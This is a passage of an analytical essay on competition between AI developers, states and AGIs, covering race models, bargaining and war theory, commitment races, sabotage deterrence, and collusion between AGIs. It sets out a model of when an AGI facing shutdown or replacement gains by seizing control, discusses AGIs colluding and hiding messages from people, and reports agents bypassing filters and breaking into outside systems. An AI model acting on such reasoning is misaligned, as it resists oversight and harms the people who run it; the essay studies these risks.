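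The largest departure from the original comes when developers can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each step by the front-runner risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits, but technology that already exists does no further harm. When each company would like to stop if the other did, and each sees at once when the other stops, either can safely stop first because it knows its rival will follow. In every equilibrium, both have then stopped by the point where another step would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still.

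This reassurance disappears if each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped, because there are then equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each company thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is middling, since it tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

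These results contradict Armstrong and colleagues less than they seem to. The teams in their model learn how strong the others are and then make a single irrevocable choice, so the knowledge can only affect how frightened a leader is. Companies that can see each other's conduct can reward restraint. Whether transparency makes a race safer therefore depends on whether it reveals a rival's strength or its conduct, and on whether anyone can still react.

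A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research, and that racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster. Both companies then do better at the slower pace once that risk exceeds roughly 10%. They may still race above that level, because each expects the other to. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high enough.

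Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide what it has built until release, because it can then gain a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI already had a stronger internal model when it launched GPT-6 Astra. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A company that also cared about harm to everyone else would have more reason to slow down.

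### An experiment with 338 people

Models describe what rational players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race in pairs. In each round a participant chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the participant's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

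Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. An exploratory analysis found that they responded to their opponents instead. When an opponent chose Unsafe in one round, the odds that the player chose Unsafe in the next were roughly 80% higher.

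The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead is estimated to make Unsafe more likely. The experiment also differs from the race that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, because a setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk. Its best-supported finding, that people copy a rival's carelessness, still helps to explain how a race could gradually worsen without anybody wanting it to.

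### The case for racing

People who want to race to build AGI often accept that it is dangerous, but they think it would be most dangerous if a hostile state built it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. In a race against China, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as calling an international safety treaty "fanciful".

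Aschenbrenner also regarded racing as a way to gain time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country could use some of a two-year lead to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion, but a two-week lead would be too short. After that, the United States could negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

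American officials have used similar language. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and says it is imperative that the United States and its allies win. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

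Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but carefully reconstruct the case for it. They find four assumptions behind it:

- Developers can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other country is racing already or probably will.

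They add that alignment researchers may need powerful AI systems, both to study and to help with their research. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research, so the delay would achieve less than it seems to.

The racing model partly supports Aschenbrenner. In the formula *s* = *d*/*e*, a longer lead allows more safety, and at *e* = 1 only a longer lead does. The model also shows why a government might knowingly accept a terrible risk. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and a rival would build its AGI with a 10% risk of disaster. The government then values the rival's attempt at 0.45, so it would rather win the race itself even at a 54% risk of disaster. This choice is reasonable if foreign domination really is half as bad as a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

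But the model takes leads as given, whereas Aschenbrenner's country has to create one by going faster. If its rival speeds up by the same amount, the lead stays the same and both have less time for safety research. A lead also makes the world safer only if the country that holds it eventually slows down to work on safety, which may be hard for a government that has just won a race by treating every delay as a danger.

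### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a state's own interest, even if the state cares nothing for the rest of the world. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs in two steps, as the table shows.

| Payoffs to two states | Neither races | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see them | 3 each | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other | 2 each |
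| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other | 1 each |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other | 1 each |

The payoff is lower when both states race because aligning AGI would remove only one of several dangers. The others include misuse, war, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Preventing these requires laws, agreements and public debate, which better AI cannot speed up much. A race also wastes much of the safety research that is supposed to make racing tolerable. Many researchers work on tests that reveal when a system is too dangerous to build or release, which are of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

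Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff to a lone racer from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Slightly better AI may give only a slight advantage. To dominate, the leader might have to be many steps ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its weights or sabotaging its data centres.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but under the payoffs in the last row, a state that takes its rival's choice as given still has no reason to hold back. It gets 3 either way if the rival doesn't race, and if the rival does race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by not racing.

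Their case therefore depends on their further argument that a state's choice affects its rival's. A state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while one that refrains can use deterrence and offers of cooperation to discourage the rival. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is worthwhile if it cuts the rival's probability of racing by at least a third, for instance from 90% to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs should be taken seriously. But any payoffs in the same order give some such threshold, so whether to race depends on how strongly one state can influence another, which is hard to measure.

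They do not say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, each state could be worse off in a race than if it simply lost, and a state should then hold back even when its rival is sure to race. The dispute is about *e*, which people put close to 1 if they think a Chinese AGI would mean permanent tyranny. Those who expect an unpleasant but survivable loss of influence put it much lower, and for them a race makes little sense.

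Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's plan more directly. He assumes that the United States could achieve superintelligence without provoking China to attack first, and could then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting a safety regime or overthrow it with tolerable losses. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. An American monopoly might also help a dictator in the United States.

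Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that China is racing. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from it. They note that OpenAI, for instance, has argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would harm America's chances against China. The US government has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on chip exports and allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

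Public statements and known spending are imperfect evidence, because a government might conceal a crash programme. But a mistaken belief that China is racing could do harm, since the United States might start racing in response and cause China to do the same. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share what they learn about alignment even if they cannot agree on anything else. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

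### What developers have done

If the racing model is right, developers will take more care when they are well ahead and less when a rival is close. Their written policies fit this quite well. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

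Other developers have also made their precautions depend on what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These clauses differ from Anthropic's because they concern a danger that somebody else has already created. If a rival has released a system that helps people make weapons, withholding an equally dangerous one protects fewer people than before. The clauses show that both companies expected competition to put pressure on their standards, though they don't show that either company has lowered them.

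The heads of these companies say they would prefer a slower race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. About a month later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, which is consistent with Amodei's answer if he wants to pause only when others do. In September he publicly called for the industry to slow down, and several of his rivals supported him.

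The pauses of 2026 are harder to explain if AI companies are only racing each other. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding success) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

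A longer interruption followed in September, when OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

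OpenAI had no real lead at the time, since GPT-6 Astra was at best about level with Anthropic's leading model. When *d* is close to zero, the formula gives an *s* close to zero unless enmity is tiny. By that formula, OpenAI should have kept training. Instead, it stopped before it had a binding agreement that others would stop too.

The most likely explanation is that a developer suffers much of the harm from its own accidents. A company whose models break into other people's computers faces investigations, lawsuits and worried customers, while its competitors may benefit. In the original model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, including the developer that causes it. The real competition also has no single finish line, so a company delayed by two weeks loses some sales but not the race.

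The pauses were also brief. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run, and had a newer model by early December. Each pause came after something had gone visibly wrong, and the companies had more to fear from another public failure than from a few weeks' delay. That might not be true of a developer who believed a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

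## The view that two AGIs could fight, or provoke their owners to war

A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might skip its own safety tests or, worse, attack. Two AGIs could also go to war over goals that neither owner gave them. In both cases, at least one side would have to prefer fighting to a deal, and it is not obvious why an intelligent party would.

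The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever settlement a war leads to, they would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.4 to each, and both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 0.4. Neither the lack of a world government to stop them nor an expectation of gaining more than they lose explains why states fight instead of agreeing on such a division.

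Fearon finds three reasons why rational leaders might miss a deal that would avoid war. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to exaggerate, so that only a real risk of war will convince the other. They may be unable to commit to a deal because one side will later gain by breaking it. Or the prize may be impossible to divide. Fearon thinks the last reason is the weakest, since disputants can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. But Clifton (2022) points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that drawing lots also requires commitment. If two countries draw lots for a holy site, the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something holds it to the agreement.

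### Attacking before a rival catches up

The commitment problem matters most for a second AGI, because it can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose a leader has a 0.8 probability of winning a war today, but only 0.5 once its rival has caught up. Whoever wins, each side loses a tenth of whatever is at stake when the war starts. A tenth of the dispute's total value lies in the present and the rest in the future.

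If the leader attacks now, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. To keep the peace, the rival can offer it everything in the present, which is worth 0.1. But once the rival has caught up, it could get 0.4 by fighting, so it won't accept less than 0.4 of what remains. The leader can then hope for at most 0.6, and waiting is worth at most

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

So the leader attacks. Both sides would have preferred a permanent division of 80 to 20, which gives the leader 0.8 instead of 0.7 and the rival 0.2 instead of 0.1. The rival would promise this today, but it would have a strong incentive to demand more later.

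The figure of 0.64 is generous, because it assumes that the leader will get the best of the later bargaining. In Fearon's own model the rising side sets the terms and offers the other only what it could get by fighting. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and even a fall in the leader's chances from 0.8 to 0.75 is enough to provoke an attack. His general condition for an attack is

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

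where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of victory now and later, δ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and *c* is what war costs the declining side, measured in periods' worth of the prize. In the example δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, so the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.01.

In this model, the leader fears the peace terms it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Good intentions on both sides don't help much, because the rival's temptation to impose those terms comes from its future strength, not its character.

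Fearon notes that the rising side could avoid war by giving away some of its new strength. European powers used to do this by compensating one another for territorial gains. A developer on the verge of AGI could give a frightened rival access to its system, or even a copy of the weights. Sharing the weights would mean deliberately creating a second AGI to prevent a war over the first, and someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears would not think this made anyone safer.

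A different commitment problem arises when striking first improves the odds of winning. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. As in Herd's scenario, the victim cannot retaliate, so repeated dealings don't help. If a side wins with probability *p*₁ when it strikes first and *p*₂ when it strikes second, peace can hold only if *p*₁ − *p*₂ is no more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If those costs are 0.1 each, peace can hold when the first to strike wins 55% of the time, but not when it wins 65%.

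Fearon doubts that states have often been in such an extreme position. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they did not think that one side would want to strike regardless of the terms of peace. AGIs might be closer to the gunslingers if one could disable another's computers with a sudden cyberattack before the other could respond. The offence-defence balance between them is therefore crucial here, as it was for pivotal acts.

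### Whether AGIs could make better bargains

AGIs might be better than states at solving both problems. Clifton describes how two AGIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves until each understood the other's strength and intentions. If an AGI feared that an inspection would expose a weakness, the copies could examine each other in isolation and report only what the parties needed to reach a bargain. To make a treaty binding, they could build a successor whose goal was to carry it out.

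An AGI might change its own goals to become more trustworthy or more frightening. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that this could help it to cooperate, make promises and threats, and resist blackmail. The change would work only if others could observe its goals, at least in part. The orthogonality thesis in the title is the claim that an intelligent system can have almost any goal. If competition rewards some goals over others, an AGI's goals may come to depend partly on which other agents exist.

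Clifton gives three reasons why these methods might fail. A less powerful AGI may be able to start a war before it can design a successor or understand an opponent's code. Even if it can do these things, they may take so long that it falls behind. And some minds may be so complicated that nobody can discover what they would fight for without running simulations that require a great deal of computation. The first two difficulties are worst early on, when the first AGI would meet the second.

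Ownership also makes inspection harder. Companies guard their weights closely, and a government is unlikely to send a rival a working copy of the system that plans its defences. Even the developers can only partly interpret the weights. Inspecting a copy is also of little use unless the inspector can check that the same system controls the weapons.

Partial progress might not help either. Clifton warns that an AGI whose commitments are somewhat more credible may make more threats, and that carrying them out could do more harm than the added credibility prevents. He also considers AGIs that have little reason to avoid conflict. For example, an AGI trained to score higher than its opponents could learn to harm them even when it also harms itself, because doing so improves its relative score. Such spite narrows the range of bargains that both sides prefer to fighting. Developers could avoid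 training methods that encourage it, but in a competitive industry they may not be looking for it.

One proposal would make threats less harmful without preventing them. A developer could give its AGI a "surrogate goal", so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against people. An extortionist would then have no reason to threaten people, and if bargaining failed, the extortionist would carry out the harmless threat.

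### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause trouble. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that AGIs which care only about future consequences will be under pressure to commit themselves as early as possible, before they have thought properly about what to commit to. He illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw away their steering wheels at once, they crash.

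In his example, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war. The definitions he mentions come from two respectable theories of fair bargaining, which can conflict. Suppose two AGIs must divide some computing power. One wants as much as it can get, while the other needs only half of the total to achieve all its goals. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here means an equal split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its best possible outcome, which here means two thirds for the first AGI and one third for the second. If the first insists on two thirds and the second on half, each sincerely believing its share is fair, their claims add up to seven sixths of the computing power.

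One objection is that an AGI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that waiting to think is risky, because an opponent who commits first can dictate terms. Another objection is that people seldom make or carry out such drastic threats. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AGI could do so by altering its own code. He thinks disaster is likely enough to deserve much more thought before anyone lets an AGI modify itself, though he doesn't claim that it is likely.

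*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes that each side choose its demand without looking at the other's, and attach only limited penalties to it. Suppose two sides each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for each point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small misjudgement does little damage.

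A large misjudgement does more damage. Under the same rule, two sides that each demand 60% keep only 20% each, and two that each demand two thirds keep nothing. The two AGIs in the computing example would destroy half of what they were trying to divide. The essay assumes that superintelligent beings would guess each other's demands accurately, but those two did not.

Its author later found a deeper flaw. An AGI might gain by making an exception for opponents who made their commitments before they could have known about the exception. If enough AGIs did so, rash, early commitment would be advantageous again. A compulsory delay before any commitment took effect could give both sides time to discover that their commitments conflicted and withdraw them, provided they had agreed on the delay before either had anything to gain by cheating.

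### An AGI that expects to lose its place

An AGI may also have reason to attack the people who run it, and this reason grows stronger if it expects a rival or a replacement. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AGI that gains a reward *r* in each period that it operates. It values each period at γ times the one before, and in each period there is a probability *p* that people will shut it down for good. If it cooperates, it can expect a total reward of

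*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

If it seizes control immediately, it pays a cost *C* and loses one period's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. It then gets

γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*.

When γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, cooperation is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AGI therefore gains by attacking unless it would lose nearly 49 periods' worth of reward in the attack.

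This result depends heavily on Saklakov's assumption that the attack always succeeds. Suppose instead that the attack can fail, that failure leaves the AGI with nothing, and that attacking has no other downside. The table shows how likely success must be before such an AGI would attack, if γ is still 0.99.

| Risk of shutdown in each period | Chance of success needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|
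| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

An AGI that expects to run undisturbed for a long time should take few chances. One that expects its developer to replace it soon, or a hostile rival to remove it, has much less to lose. Its successor may have different goals, so from its point of view replacement may be no better than shutdown. Frontier models now succeed each other within months, so a misaligned AGI that reasoned this way would be near the bottom of the table.

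An AGI that is growing stronger may still do better to wait. Suppose its chance of overcoming humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AGIs that would afterwards fight over the spoils grows by half each year. Its prospects keep improving, so it should wait about seven years, until it is nearly certain to defeat humanity. If the two growth rates are swapped, its prospects are best today, and it should attack at once even though its chance of overcoming humanity is only 1%. A weak AGI with fast-improving rivals would therefore be both the most likely to attack and the most likely to fail. People might learn a lot from a series of such failures, if none was too destructive.

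All this applies only to an AGI that wants to keep pursuing its own goal and is willing to harm people to do so. Saklakov models an aligned AGI as one for which the cost *C* is enormous, so it never attacks, however soon it is due to be replaced. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* doubts that even misaligned AGIs would usually fight, since creatures with conflicting aims in nature mostly settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. This shows that rivals need not fight. But few animals can permanently eliminate a competitor with one surprise attack, and that possibility is what makes the gunslingers' position so dangerous.

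### States that expect a rival's AGI

States already have armies, so they could start a war over AGI before any AGI could fight one. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, compares them to passengers who crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. A state might attack merely because it believes a rival is making progress toward AGI.

Hearing that the rival's AGI was safe would not reassure them either. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023) argues that an obedient AGI would greatly strengthen its owner's values at the expense of everyone else's, and that states or institutions which felt threatened might strike first. The author imagines a person about to press a button that will launch an aligned AGI. Everyone on Earth walks past in turn, hears what the AGI will do, and may shoot the person to stop the launch. The author doubts that the person would survive the first hundred visitors.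 A commenter replied that the same reasoning would have counted against industrialisation, and that companies might sell AGIs which serve whatever purposes their customers have. This is a good answer if many people can buy an AGI before any owner becomes dominant, but not if the first owner can stop them.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash from the research organisation RAND, examines what would tempt a state to attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, the danger depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. This fits the bargaining model, where the leading side's decision depends on how far it expects its chances to fall. It also makes advising governments awkward, because a warning that AGI will transform the balance of power may lead them to prepare for it sensibly, or convince them that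 they must act before it is too late.

Fearon himself thinks the fear of a sudden shift in power is exaggerated. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons at once, and nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans by a physical lottery, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. An AGI could design a very good missile shield, but people would still have to build it and make thousands of decisions about how to use it.

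He complains that scenarios in which AGI has any power imaginable make it impossible to discuss policy sensibly. If an AGI could brainwash every general, there would be bigger problems than nuclear weapons. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons and spread distrust.

Fearon's earlier model shows how much nuclear weapons matter. In the numerical example, the leader is certain to attack if each side's losses from war would be below about 0.13, but never attacks if they would be above 0.7. Losses from a nuclear exchange would surely be higher than that, so his argument is a strong one against open war as long as the leader believes its opponent could retaliate. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the same volume, stresses the importance of beliefs. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces may still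 attack while it can.

Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, thinks the most dangerous time is the period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities. She suggests that faster and more open progress could make the world more stable. This would help with the problem of private information but do less for the commitment problem, since the leader in the example attacks while knowing exactly how strong its rival will become.

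### Deterrence by sabotage

A covert cyberattack on a data centre costs far less than a war, so fear of nuclear retaliation may not prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. They argue that any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence threatens all the others, because everyone is in danger if it loses control of its AI, and its rivals may be at its mercy if it keeps control. Those rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, by secretly spoiling its training runs or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try to gain sole control.

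Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction** (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. They believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy, but that states must work to keep it stable. They recommend that states tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of what happens inside. MAIM is meant for great powers, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on tracking AI chips and protecting model weights to keep terrorists from obtaining dangerous AI.

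The comparison with nuclear deterrence has drawn much of the criticism. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a bid for superintelligence has no such obvious beginning, so a rival may not notice it in time. The rival also cannot be confident that sabotage will do more than delay it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also reject the analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and worry that threats of sabotage could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. Sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, has to come before the feared event, so a state cannot wait until it is certain.

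The two threats also differ in what the offender stands to lose. A state that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while a state whose AI project is sabotaged loses mainly the project. If sole control of superintelligence were worth ten times as much as the project, the threat of sabotage would deter the attempt only if sabotage were more than 91% likely to succeed. A state that thought its defences gave it a one-in-five chance of avoiding sabotage would go ahead. The threat of a wider war would change this calculation, but it would also bring back the danger the scheme is supposed to avoid.

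David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offers a more sympathetic criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He thinks deterrence needs clearer limits, and that states must set them well before AI can rapidly improve itself, because after that there may be no time to respond. Earlier limits would leave more time for warning and negotiation, but they would also require states to give up AI systems that are profitable and not yet dangerous, which makes this version of MAIM much more like a treaty.

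Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that states can deter each other without perfectly sharp limits and that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear powers have always left some doubt about what would provoke them, but they could agree on what a nuclear explosion was, whereas AI companies disagree about whether they have already built an AGI.

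*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that great powers rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience rather than threats of preventive war. Kreps and colleagues describe a mixture of methods that Mueller considers: a state can protect its AGI project so that an attack seems futile, threaten to punish an attacker, or offer its rivals information and technology so that they have less reason to attack. Punishment is especially difficult because a state whose training run fails may not know whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary fault. Protection can alarm rivals, who may think that a state making its data centres impossible to sabotage is preparing a bid for dominance.

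### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot yet observe two AGIs commanding rival armies, but they have tested language models in simulated conflicts. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

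The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total, and at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had established their credibility, which weakens the hope that AGIs will keep the peace by making credible commitments. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, much like the leader in Fearon's model, who fights because its position is about to get worse.

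These results come from three models playing a game, and the game may explain much of what they did. Payne chose the subjects of the crises and the available actions. The models had no information that their choices could destroy real cities, and they may have imitated the fiction and strategic writing in their training data, where a crisis that ends in quiet compromise makes a less interesting story. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure anything rare. Still, a government that asked such a model for advice in a real crisis would be relying on the same training data, and it would be unwise to assume that the model would be more cautious then.

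Models from different companies can also behave differently. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied how likely each match was to end after any given round. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this served them badly, and Anthropic's was the most forgiving. A developer that has tested its AGI only against copies of itself may therefore have little idea how it will treat a rival's. A rival could not safely rely on past behaviour either, since a later OpenAI model became very aggressive under Payne's deadlines.

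## The view that AGIs could side with one another against people

If two AGIs avoid a war by making a bargain, that bargain might harm everyone else. **Collusion** is cooperation between AI systems against the people they ought to serve. Those who fear it think another AGI would be a better partner for a misaligned AGI than any human, even if the two AGIs had very different goals. The second AGI would then add to the first's power instead of limiting it.

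*AGI Ruin* gives the short version of this argument. Yudkowsky thinks that twenty superintelligences with different goals, living alongside humanity, would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. People could not join the agreement because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so cannot tell whether it will keep a deal.

The argument has three premises: the AGIs face a common obstacle, they can divide what they gain by removing it, and they can trust each other enough to try. Two AGIs can face a common obstacle without liking each other. Suppose each wants all the Earth's resources for a project incompatible with the other's, and people can switch both of them off. If the AGIs remove the people and then toss a coin for the resources, each has a 50% chance of getting them all, whereas each gets nothing if people switch them both off. Both therefore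 prefer the coin toss, even though each would like the other gone.

An AGI would be indifferent between these outcomes only if it minded its rival's success as much as it valued its own. Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that anyone could build such a pair. Developers can easily describe the opposite of a goal, but they cannot yet train a model to have exactly the goal they choose.

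Having humanity as a common obstacle is not enough to make two AGIs side with each other, because people could be allies too. If humanity is still strong enough to threaten both AGIs, either could gain by joining humanity against the other. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together although their aims were hardly compatible, and an AGI could conceivably form a similar alliance with people who do not share its goals. The case for collusion therefore needs a reason why AGIs would make better partners for each other than people would for either.

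### Why an AGI might prefer another AGI

Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, gives several reasons in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*. He supposes that multiple labs reach AGI at about the same time, that none has solved alignment, and that people hope to stay in control by playing the AGIs off against each other.

One reason is that superintelligences could probably solve the alignment problem for themselves. They could then design a joint successor whose values were a weighted sum of their own, and hand over all their resources to it. This would settle how to divide the gains, and if each could check the design, they would not need to trust one another. People who had not solved alignment could not tell whether the successor included human values, so they could not safely join the agreement. An AGI could explain the solution to them, but it would have no reason to,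 because another party would mean a smaller share for everyone else. Ruthenis concedes that each AGI might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but he expects them to manage this problem at least as well as states manage treaties.

He also argues that AGIs may not need to negotiate. There are fewer ways to reason well than badly, so as AGIs improve they should come to think more alike and predict each other better. He compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate rooms. A third suspect, whom neither knows, tells a different story and looks like the liar. The first two bear him no ill will, but they cannot predict his story. If the AGIs are allowed to exchange text, they might also hide messages in it that only another superintelligence would notice.

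Ruthenis accepts these arguments but thinks the conclusion would hold without them. Powerful groups that hate each other have often cooperated to exploit weaker ones, and he thinks this happens because they talk to each other much more than to their victims. In his example, two rival nations want to colonise the same territory, and a clever member of a local tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The offer is good, and the nation considers it seriously. But it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe, and it cannot resist hinting at the offer to gain an advantage in some other dispute. The rival works out the plan and makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the territory.

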